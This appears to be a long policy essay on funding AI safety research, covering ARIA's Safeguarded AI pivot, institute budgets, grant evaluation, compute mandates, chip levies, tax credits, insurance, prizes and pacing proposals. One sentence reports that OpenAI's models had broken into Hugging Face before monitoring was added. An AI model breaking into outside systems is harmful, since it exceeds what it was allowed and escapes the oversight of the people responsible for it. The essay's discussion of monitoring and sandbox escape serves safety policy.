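A single missed round does not prove that the programme failed, and the institute might sensibly be waiting for results from the first 60 projects. But a professor cannot take on a doctoral student for four years on the basis of one grant, and the shortlisted teams that narrowly lost had good reason to keep their plans ready for the summer. The £120 million announced in October could pay for another round, though the Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards and did not mention grants.

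### A mission agency

A mission agency gives a single programme director a goal, a budget and the freedom to start and stop projects. The agency accepts that most projects may fail, provided the few that succeed are important enough. Britain's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which received at least £1 billion for all its fields in the 2025 spending review. Its main AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million.

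The programme set out to provide mathematical guarantees that AI systems would behave safely in the real world. Several teams would build software tools for describing a system and proving things about it. A single non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools. Other teams would then test the result in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as energy networks and clinical trials.

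Only the tools have survived in roughly their original form. In November 2025 the programme director, David Dalrymple, cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. Up to five teams had already received money for three and a half months of work on their bids. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no bid would win, and when a colleague suggested stopping at once, the agency's chief executive agreed.

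ARIA then dropped the next round of trials in energy, medicine and similar fields, though existing projects ran to their planned end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the trials were based on the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which events had disproved. A revised plan in May 2026 moved the programme towards cybersecurity, and Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser.

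Teams can now apply to ARIA at any time for money to build security software whose main properties have been proved by computer. ARIA reviews applications each quarter and may fund none of them. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build.

The cancellation is the best example in this field of a public funder acting on additionality. Dalrymple asked whether the work would happen without public money, decided that most of it would, and kept the £18 million. Few grant committees would have done that a few days before a deadline, with five teams waiting. Dalrymple also gave a reason specific enough for anyone to check against what commercial models can do today.

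The later changes are harder to judge. The programme began as an attempt to make powerful AI safe to use, and it is now largely an attempt to protect other software from attack. A proven firewall for a power station or a proven sandbox for AI agents would be valuable. But the shift could be either a sensible response to new facts or a drift towards whatever the programme can demonstrate soon. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because in both cases they would see a new plan with a good explanation.

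The toolkit may also speed up progress in AI capabilities. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use it to train their next models in formal reasoning, and thinks this would benefit both sides, since better models would make the tools more useful. ARIA should still count this spillover as a drawback, even if the benefit turns out to be larger.

Failed projects are a poor sign of trouble in an agency that expects most projects to fail. More worrying signs are a director who never stops a project and a goal that keeps changing so that no result could count against it. The new cybersecurity work is easier to check than the old programme was, because evaluators can see whether the attacking team gets in and whether anyone outside the programme installs the software.

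### Free computing power

A government can also lend outside researchers the computing power they lack for experiments on large models. In its 2025 spending review, the British government promised to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, twentyfold and to spend up to £750 million on a new machine in Edinburgh. In the United States, a House committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to put a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource, into law. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, fears that advanced research will otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

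One public supercomputer can serve many projects, and the government does not have to guess which idea will work. But these machines serve every kind of research, so unless the government reserves time for safety work, most of the hours will go to medicine, climate models and making AI more capable. A scheme without reserved time is good science policy, but it can hardly be counted as AI safety funding.

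Companies have started to donate computing power too. The chip maker Nvidia will give safety research in Britain $50 million of computing power a year for five years, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026), though Nvidia had not decided how to divide it among laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million to the new biosecurity laboratory, though this is mostly credit for using their models, not cash, according to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

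Credits are worth less than their face value. If running a model costs a company 40% of the list price, £100 million in credits costs it £40 million. A laboratory can't pay salaries with credits, and they usually allow researchers to query a model but not examine its internals, which rules out much interpretability research. They also tie the work to the donor's products. Measured at face value, the two companies' contributions will make up about two-thirds of the biosecurity laboratory's resources. This dependence would matter more at a body that tests the companies' models, but the laboratory could still find it awkward to conclude that a donor's model helps people make weapons.

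Donations of computing power can fail in two ways, both easy to detect if someone tracks how the donations are used. Idle machines and unspent credits mean that researchers lacked something else, probably staff. If nearly all the published work concerns one donor's models, the donation has steered the research. The Alignment Project reduces both problems by offering computing power together with a grant, so that a team has people to use it.

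### Smaller budgets in America and Australia

Britain spends far more on its institute than the other countries with available figures. The table uses numbers from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, and from American and Australian news reports, converted at approximate 2026 exchange rates. The British row leaves out the extra £120 million because the Treasury announced it without saying what period it covers.

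| Country | Announced budget | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £240 million in the 2025 spending review | £60 million |
| United States | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | £7.5 million |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | £6 million |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | £5 million |
| Australia | A$30 million over four years | £4 million |

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under President Biden it was called the AI Safety Institute. No statute establishes it, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Obernolte that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename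 it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriations law. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's duties and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many top technical experts the center could hire. That limit could matter more than the budget, since extra money would be of little use if the center could not hire the experts it needed.

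Appropriations for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, remain unsettled. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills on 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion for these agencies and lists AI among the research fields the bill supports to make America more competitive. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and negotiations were continuing when the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* appeared. An institute that learns its budget two months or more into the year will struggle to compete for staff with companies that can make an offer in a week.

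In July 2026 the American government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research, even though federal research funding as a whole will fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is 500 times the most that CAISI could receive for 2026.

Australia announced its institute in November 2025. It has A$3.5 million for its first financial year, a sum senators have questioned, according to AAP's *AI on a budget Aussie watchdog trails global peers*. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, defended the institute, saying it could protect Australians. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, wants to raise its budget to A$100 million a year, about 13 times the present average. She notes that this would be tiny next to a federal budget of A$735 billion (Chaney 2026, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all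 the difference*, Pearls and Irritations).

Chaney mainly argues that British testers saw Anthropic's Mythos model early because their institute was well funded, while Australia had no such opportunity. She adds that businesses that test and certify AI will settle in countries with respected institutions, and that a government without experts may regulate too heavily out of caution.

The argument about expertise is persuasive. A$7.5 million a year pays for perhaps 20 or 30 specialists and little computing power, which is not enough to both check a frontier model and advise every ministry. The argument about access looks weaker than it did when Chaney wrote in April 2026. A bigger budget makes an institute more useful to developers but gives it no power over them, and in September 2026 the White House was able to hold up tests at the best-funded institute simply because the developers were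 American.

If the institute's budget jumped from A$3.5 million to A$100 million, the money would also be hard to spend well. Australia could instead raise the budget in steps, for instance to A$25 million once the institute has hired a core team, and further once a developer or regulator has acted on its findings. Meanwhile, Australia can pay others for some research, and has already joined the Alignment Project as a funder.

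### How to tell whether a programme works

Official evaluation has barely started. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, lists its latest work in *Science and innovation*. The list includes value-for-money reports on research grants (May 2025) and research infrastructure (March 2026), but none on the AI Security Institute or Safeguarded AI. Most of what the public knows about these programmes therefore comes from the bodies that run them.

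Grant programmes should first consider whether the research would happen without their money. Through its Challenge Fund, the AI Security Institute offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", but every applicant will claim to meet that condition.

A better check would be to ask the Alignment Project's 41 rejected finalists whether they did their research anyway with other money. Suppose that, after two years, 25 of them had. If the winners would have found other money at the same rate, about 61% of the £27 million replaced funding from elsewhere, and the programme paid for less than £11 million of new research. The true figure would probably be even lower, since the winners had stronger proposals and would probably have found other funders more easily. The survey would cost almost nothing because the institute already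 has the finalists' addresses.

A further test is whether anyone used the results. Papers and citations are weak evidence of this, because researchers can cite one another without affecting any product. Narayan has described the institute's job as working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", according to Computer Weekly. That is a good standard because the results can be counted. For a testing institute, the count should cover weaknesses that the developer's own tests had missed. For grants, it should cover methods that a developer or regulator adopted, though adoption may take several years.

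Independence from company funders is harder to measure, and the British programmes are not yet independent enough. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also fund it. A Google DeepMind scientist sits on the advisory board. An independent panel reviewed the final applications, but each funder scored them by its own criteria, according to fundsforNGOs. A company could therefore favour research that suits it without breaking any rule. Pooling the companies' money and leaving the scoring to people who do not work for them would remedy this.

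Because the field is small, conflicts of interest can also arise without any company being involved. Yoshua Bengio is on the same advisory board, and one of the grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. This does not show that Bengio had any part in the decision, and LawZero's plan for an AI system with as little independent agency as possible may well deserve the money. A funder can settle such doubts by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

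A more serious case arose at ARIA in 2026, when its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a job at Anthropic and at first intended to keep both roles. Officials learned of this on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026). After the appointment became public on 2 September, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called it "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned two days later but stayed until November under stricter rules, which barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic.

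The safeguards may have been adequate, since Clifford was to stay out of any decision that could benefit Anthropic. But officials were ready to let the chair of a public research agency work for a company with a large interest in that agency's field, and they changed course only after outsiders found out. McDonald has since asked staff to look at stronger procedures. A simple rule against holding both kinds of post at once would have avoided the problem.

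Retention matters because an institute's main asset is its staff, whom companies would pay much more. The figure of "over 100" technical experts does not measure how long they stay. If a quarter leave each year, only 42% of the original team remains after three years, and the institute spends much of its time training replacements. Where they go matters too, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge its models leniently, although former testers can do some good inside a company. An institute should publish its yearly turnover, how long its vacancies stay open, and how many leavers join companies it tests.

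Finally, a funder should decide in advance what would make it stop funding, while nobody's job depends on the answer. A grant scheme should close if most of its rejected finalists go ahead with their projects anyway. A strand of a mission programme should close when companies overtake it, as ARIA's did. If an institute goes a year without early access to most of the leading models, it should move its testing money to other research until it regains that access. Closing an entire institute is a much bigger step, because a government may need years to reassemble a hundred specialists.

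## Making developers pay for safety research

Public institutes and grants use taxpayers' money to address a risk that a few companies create. A government could instead require those companies to do safety research, or collect money from them to fund research by others. The table lists five ways to shift the work or its cost to the companies, although under one of them, a tax credit, taxpayers would still pay most of the cost.

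| Instrument | Who bears the cost | What it encourages | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required share of research budget or computing power | The developer, and its customers through higher prices or worse service | More of whatever counts as safety research | Relabelling capability research |
| Levy on AI chips | Everyone who buys or rents the chips | Using less computing power | Renting chips abroad |
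| Tax credit | Taxpayers | More spending on whatever qualifies | Claiming for work already planned |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | Preventing the accidents that the policy covers | Buying cover from an insurer the developer owns |
| Prize | Whoever puts up the money | One specified result | Passing the test without solving the problem |

### Shares promised and shares proposed

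In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over the next four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to 20%. They said managers set the team's allocation each quarter and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

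The pledge was also too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. The percentage applied only to OpenAI's stock of computing power in July 2023. If that stock doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. A law would have to state the period, the total to which the percentage applies, and who checks compliance.

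In *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues repeated the 2023 call for a one-third share to go to safety research. They meant a third of research budgets, which, unlike a share of computing power, includes salaries.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that American developers spend at least 25% of their computing power on safety research or donate it to outside safety non-profits. At least another 70% would have to serve outside customers, a requirement meant mainly to slow development, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and rise once the rules worked. Anthropic spends 6% of its research computing on safety. If research takes three-quarters of the company's computing power, that is about 4.5% of the total, and a 25% minimum would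 require more than a fivefold increase.

Recent voluntary commitments do not include such numbers. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord does not specify how much computing power should go to safety research.

### Customers or capability research

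A company that has to do more safety research must take the computing power from something else. Gan models a single developer that starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers, and compares taking the extra power from capability research with taking it from customers. In the model, a regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible during 18 months of rapid progress, while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each new capability arrives.

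In the model, some of the danger comes from each month that a capable AI model is in use, and some from each step to a stronger one. Halving capability research's share of computing power delays those steps, but it only stretches the 18 months to about 22, because the pace of research depends on the square root of the computing power used and total computing power doubles every six months.

Taking one percentage point of computing power from capability research removes 25% more risk than taking it from customers, because the extra time for safety research lowers risk by more than the longer use of each model raises it.

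But the delay also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. They may also wait longer for more computing power, because capability research needs its share until the period of rapid progress ends. After that, some or all of that share could serve customers. The table shows how much this matters.

| Customers' share of computing power afterwards | Cost to customers of a point taken from capability research, compared with a point taken from them directly | Cheaper source of safety work |
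|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all that is freed) | 68% higher | Customers |
| 45% (they can use none of it) | 6% lower | Capability research |

Taking a point from capability research removes 25% more risk than taking one from customers, so it is worthwhile as long as customers lose less than 25% more. In Gan's main calculation, this holds when customers' share afterwards would be below 63.5%. Above that threshold, delay keeps customers waiting for a large gain, so they lose less for the same reduction in risk if the computing power is taken from them now.

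The threshold assumes that capability research starts with half of the computing power. If it starts with more, losing one percentage point slows it less. Once its share exceeds about 64%, capability research is the cheaper source no matter how much customers could use later. The 64% figure is close to the first threshold only by coincidence.

According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users, and Gan concludes that extra safety work should come out of capability research. Anthropic's accounts offer some support for this but do not settle the matter. Excluding free users and internal use, the research share could be below 64%, and the share not spent on paying customers was only 62% in 2025.

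The answer also depends on how quickly extra computing power loses its value to customers. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of its quantity. Capability research should pay in both rows of the table if the value grew with the fourth root instead, and customers should pay in both if it grew with the three-quarters power. A regulator would struggle to establish which of these is closest to the truth, so the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for deciding whom to charge.

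The reductions in the chance of catastrophe described earlier, from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, depend on doing much of the safety research early. In the 75% case, the developer starts by devoting more than a third of its computing power to safety research and cuts that share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. If the share instead stayed at 14.8% throughout, with the same loss of service to customers, the chance would fall only to about 58%. A law requiring a fixed percentage would therefore achieve less than three-quarters of the possible reduction in that case.

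These percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project chose the 75% "for the sake of example", along with an estimate that strict regulation could lower it to 40%. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would produce that fall, so the model assumes from the start that the research works well. With safety research only a quarter as productive and nothing else changed, the starting risk rises to 97.9%, and a constant share of about the same size lowers it only to 96.8%.

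### Deciding what counts as safety research

If a developer can label capability research as safety research, it can meet any required share without changing its plans. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find the two very hard to tell apart, because companies know more about their own work than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of both. For example, if a team finds out why an agent ignores some of its instructions and fixes the fault, the agent becomes both safer and more useful, so two honest auditors could classify the project differently.

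Companies do not yet keep the accounts an auditor would need. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% figure is based on best-effort labels. The company's share filing states that it manages computing power as one pool rather than by individual task. However, Anthropic plans to let the outside evaluators it admits monitor such figures.

Anthropic has shown that a company can produce a detailed inventory of its research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types. Its model Claude then judged how much of the work AI was doing. An auditor could label the same tasks as safety or capability work, but should not leave the labelling to the developer's own model.

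The AI Futures Project would avoid most of this labelling by making companies publish the results and code of all work done under the safety minimum. A company that did capability research under the minimum would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every rival, so it would have little reason to cheat. Outsiders could also spot flagrant violations in the published work.

The drawback is that companies would not want to run safety experiments on their newest systems if doing so revealed how those systems work. They might use older or simpler ones instead, which would make the results less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions, for instance for code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors decide on requests for others. Some safety findings also need to stay secret because publishing them would help attackers, as with a new way around a model's safeguards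 that nobody has fixed yet.

The group proposes instead that the research stay private and that auditors estimate how much the company would gain from any capability advances it produced. The regulator would then adjust the required share. Gan's results support measuring this spillover. Gan tested rules that a regulator has to choose before knowing how safety research works. Uncertainty about the research's productivity added little risk, but not knowing whether it also advanced capabilities added up to 5.9 percentage points. Spillover makes a rule cheaper for customers, so a regulator who knew about it could have required more safety work.

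Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic itself cautions about this. To reach a high minimum, a company could run wasteful experiments that it lacks the people to interpret. If routine monitoring like OpenAI's counted, a company could also meet much of a 25% minimum without doing any new research. Rules should therefore exclude computing power used to operate safeguards from the minimum and set a separate requirement for it.

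A minimum share for customers has loopholes too. An outside firm could buy service as a customer, use it to generate training data, and sell the data back to the developer. The AI Futures Project proposes banning developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and enforcing the ban with embedded auditors and whistleblower protection.

### A levy on chips

Under a chip levy, officials would count chips, collect the money and choose the research projects themselves, so they would not need to audit research inside companies. Gan notes that Jones ends the 2025 paper on AI safety spending by asking whether such a tax should fund safety research. If half of the roughly $310 billion that America invests in AI each year is spent on chips, a 1% levy would raise about $1.5 billion, nearly three times what philanthropists gave the field in 2025.

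Hospitals and universities that buy the same chips would also pay the levy, unless the law exempted them. A developer could avoid it by renting computing power abroad or by designing chips just outside the legal definition. If the levy were 1%, few companies would find either worth the trouble.

A much higher levy would change how developers behave, but not necessarily for the better. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

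performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more powerful. With two identical developers, raising the price of computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

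Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a steep levy makes each developer halve both uses. If θ is 1.5, each developer's odds of avoiding disaster improve by about 19%, because the systems are weaker and easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen by about 16%, because the lost safety research matters more. Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. A small levy hardly affects either use, so an official can judge it simply as a way to raise money.

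### Tax credits

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), offer a plan for a government that will not regulate AI for fear of losing a race with China. They estimate that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research and incentives for consumers to choose secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from developers that turn out to be unsafe and spend the money on public safety programmes. They argue that tax credits can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

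This makes the plan easier to pass than a mandate, since companies have little reason to fight it. But a credit also pays for research that would have happened anyway. Suppose a 25% credit persuades a developer to raise its safety spending from $400 million to $500 million. The government gives up $125 million in tax to get $100 million of new research, and would have done better to fund the research directly. A credit on the increase alone would cost $25 million, though the company could hold spending down one year to claim a larger increase the next.

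A tax credit, like a required share, also gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research, and tax inspectors are less likely than technical auditors to notice. A developer that makes a loss may owe no income tax, so the credit would not affect it unless the government paid the credit in cash or let the developer use it in later years.

Recovering tax benefits comes closer than any other part of the plan to making developers pay. It would work like a fine, but if the government can take back only what it gave, the fine would be very small compared with the damage from a serious accident. Recovery might also discourage unsafe developers, whose research matters most, from claiming the credit.

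### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to prevent accidents. An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster can inspect developers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. Trout notes that insurers in other industries have enforced private safety codes and funded safety research.

An insurer that covered several developers might fund safety research that no single developer would. In the earlier example, a safety method cost $60 million and saved each of five developers $20 million. An insurer that covered all five would avoid $100 million in claims, so it would gain $40 million by paying for the research. If each developer had a different insurer, each insurer would save only $20 million, and none would pay. This helps explain why Trout favours one specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders.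 It would cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout doubts that such an insurer would emerge without a legal mandate.

Even a well-designed insurer would not fund the research in several situations. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to prevent the next $99 billion of damage. If clients can leave each year, it has little reason to fund work that takes a decade. No insurer would have to pay claims after human extinction, so premiums cannot reflect that risk. Insurance is therefore most useful against large accidents that the insurer and its clients would survive, and it gives insurers much less reason to study the risk of losing control of future AI systems.

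Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer bears the full loss has less reason to be careful. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect, and cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers or settling for superficial safety checks. A developer could also set up its own insurer and pay the premiums to itself, which Trout would prohibit.

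### Prizes

A prize lets the funder pay for a result without having to audit the work behind it. A government could use a levy on developers to fund a $20 million prize for a sandbox that professional attackers fail to break out of within six months. The government would pay nothing if every team failed, and it could require the winner to publish the design.

Prizes suit problems where judges can recognise success, such as software security. They are poorly suited to alignment theory, because nobody can yet specify what a winning entry must achieve. A team might also build something that withstands the judges' attacks but not other people's, or a company might collect the prize for a method it already had.

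Prizes also put the financial risk on researchers. If ten equally good teams compete for $20 million, each wins $2 million on average. A team that would have to spend $5 million has no financial reason to enter, and a university group may not have $5 million to spend. Small grants for the early stages would bring in more teams, but the government would then be choosing projects again.

### Whether mandates entrench large companies

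Sacks's objection that fixed costs favour large companies applies only partly to these measures. Under a required percentage, a company with a tenth of the computing power owes a tenth as much safety research, so that cost is not fixed. The costs of the audit and of negotiating an insurance policy that covers catastrophes are closer to fixed.

The 70% minimum for customers would be worse for newcomers. A start-up still training its first model has no customers, so it could comply only by leaving most of its chips idle. A mutual insurer owned by the leading developers could also overcharge a new rival or refuse to cover it, which would keep the rival out of the market if insurance were mandatory. A chip levy is the most neutral of the five instruments, because it rises with the number of chips a company buys and needs no audit of its research.

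Compulsory publication would help small companies, since they could use safety methods that larger rivals had paid for. A government could also limit the share and insurance requirements to developers that use more than a certain amount of computing power, and count companies under common ownership together so that a large developer could not avoid the requirements by splitting itself up. Smaller developers would still pay the levy, and their most dangerous models could still face tests.

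In some economic models, entrenchment makes AI safer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it is free to concentrate on safety. But a modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often raises the risk. The model assumes that the prize for winning is fixed and does not count the harm a single dominant company could do with its power, so it does not give a government good reason to choose a winner.

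## Measures needed alongside research: pacing, mandatory testing and resilience

Requiring developers to pay for safety research would produce more of it, but findings improve safety only if someone acts on them. Even good research may come after dangerous systems already exist, or may have no effect because developers do not adopt it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up (Amodei, 2026). If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will increase 32-fold during an 18-month research project.

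Adoption matters just as much. OpenAI added its new monitoring only after its models had broken into Hugging Face. In the earlier example of a $1 billion programme, developers had a 10% chance of adopting the method it produced. A law that raised this chance to 50% would make the programme five times as valuable without extra research. The programme would then remove 1/400 of the risk, which is almost enough to justify it even on the low estimate.

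Pacing would give researchers more time, and mandatory testing would give developers a reason to use the research. Resilience would limit the damage when prevention fails.

### The July letter and the November plan

Pacing means slowing or spacing out AI development so that safety work can keep up. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

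The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, followed in July. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They want the tools for pacing to be ready but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

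About half of the signatures counted on the first evening came from Anthropic, where roughly 10% of staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The letter is therefore better evidence of the views of senior researchers, many of whom signed, than of the industry's workforce as a whole.

The signatories want the government's help because of competitive pressure. Nolan reports that the companies want a neutral body to verify that everyone is slowing down together. One OpenAI signatory also mentioned competition law, which could make it illegal for rivals to agree privately to slow down.

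In November Amodei proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Outsiders would test and audit the models, and evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block risky training. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve AI.

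The speed limit would be a waiting period. A company could not use a much more capable model to help build future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The rule would not stop customers from using the model during the wait.

The waiting period would delay the next model by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. The work done during a 90-day wait would have taken 60 days with the new model, so the next model arrives 30 days late. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the same work would have taken nine days, so the next model arrives 81 days late. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is contributing most to its own improvement, which is when the rule's supporters most want a delay.

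A company could also get around the rule by making a series of small upgrades, none much more capable than the last. Regulators would have to decide what counts as helping to build a model. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and the rule is not meant to stop that.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. With the same 1.5-fold speed-up, this would delay the next model by less than five days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites pressure from investors and competitors as the reason for choosing 14 days instead of the recommended 60 to 90. Anthropic is giving up more through its other steps. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next models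 by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

### Stopping altogether, or not slowing at all

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay such AI by 84 days, and only if no progress happened during the waits. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, even if its competitors do not.

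Support for some kind of halt is broad. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. But the signatories asked for a prohibition that binds everyone, which is different from asking one company to stop.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He also says American frontier companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. If so, a company that stopped alone would delay the most advanced systems by only a few months, unless its example persuaded others to stop or governments to act.

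Supporters of pacing AI development and supporters of stopping it disagree mainly about whether extra time makes the next step safer. Pacing lowers the risk at each step if researchers can use a three-month wait to find and fix a model's faults. But if nobody has a method that would work on far more capable systems, and three months will not produce one, waiting only postpones the danger. Someone who believes this has little reason to accept pacing as a compromise, except as practice for a halt.

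David Sacks opposes both. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe. Constantin reported that in September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. His approach would avoid giving the industry favourable rules, but it leaves each company under the competitive pressure described in the July letter.

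Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but questions why the industry should police itself. His objection is a good reason to let a public agency set the waiting period instead of Amodei, but not a reason to drop the waiting period altogether.

### What a delay costs

Slower development also slows growth and delays medical advances. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. Charles Jones, the economist whose spending model appeared earlier, weighs such losses against the risk of extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The figures here come from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

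In Jones's simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but also brings a yearly chance of extinction. Continuing is worthwhile as long as:

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Jones values a year of life at about 6 years of consumption for an average American. At a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain, so people should continue. At a risk of 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop at once. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the method.

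How long to continue depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. People should accept the 1% annual risk for 40 years, which adds up to a one-in-three chance of extinction, to become 55 times as rich. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, however high income rises. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

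A second version of the model assumes the risk arises only once, when people adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, first if AI only raises growth to 10%, and then if it also halves death rates, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | AI only raises growth | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

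Longer lives make such a difference because, unlike extra income, they do not become less valuable as people get richer. More money adds little for someone who is already rich, but a lower chance of dying from cancer still offsets an equal increase in the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

Jones's equations also show how much a year's delay in adopting AI must lower the risk to be worthwhile. With γ at 2 and a 4% risk from adopting AI now, the delay must lower the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points if AI only speeds up growth. If AI would also halve death rates, the delay must lower the risk by about 0.58 points, because an extra 0.5% of the population would die during the wait. A delay that cut the risk by a tenth, from 4% to 3.6%, would therefore be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

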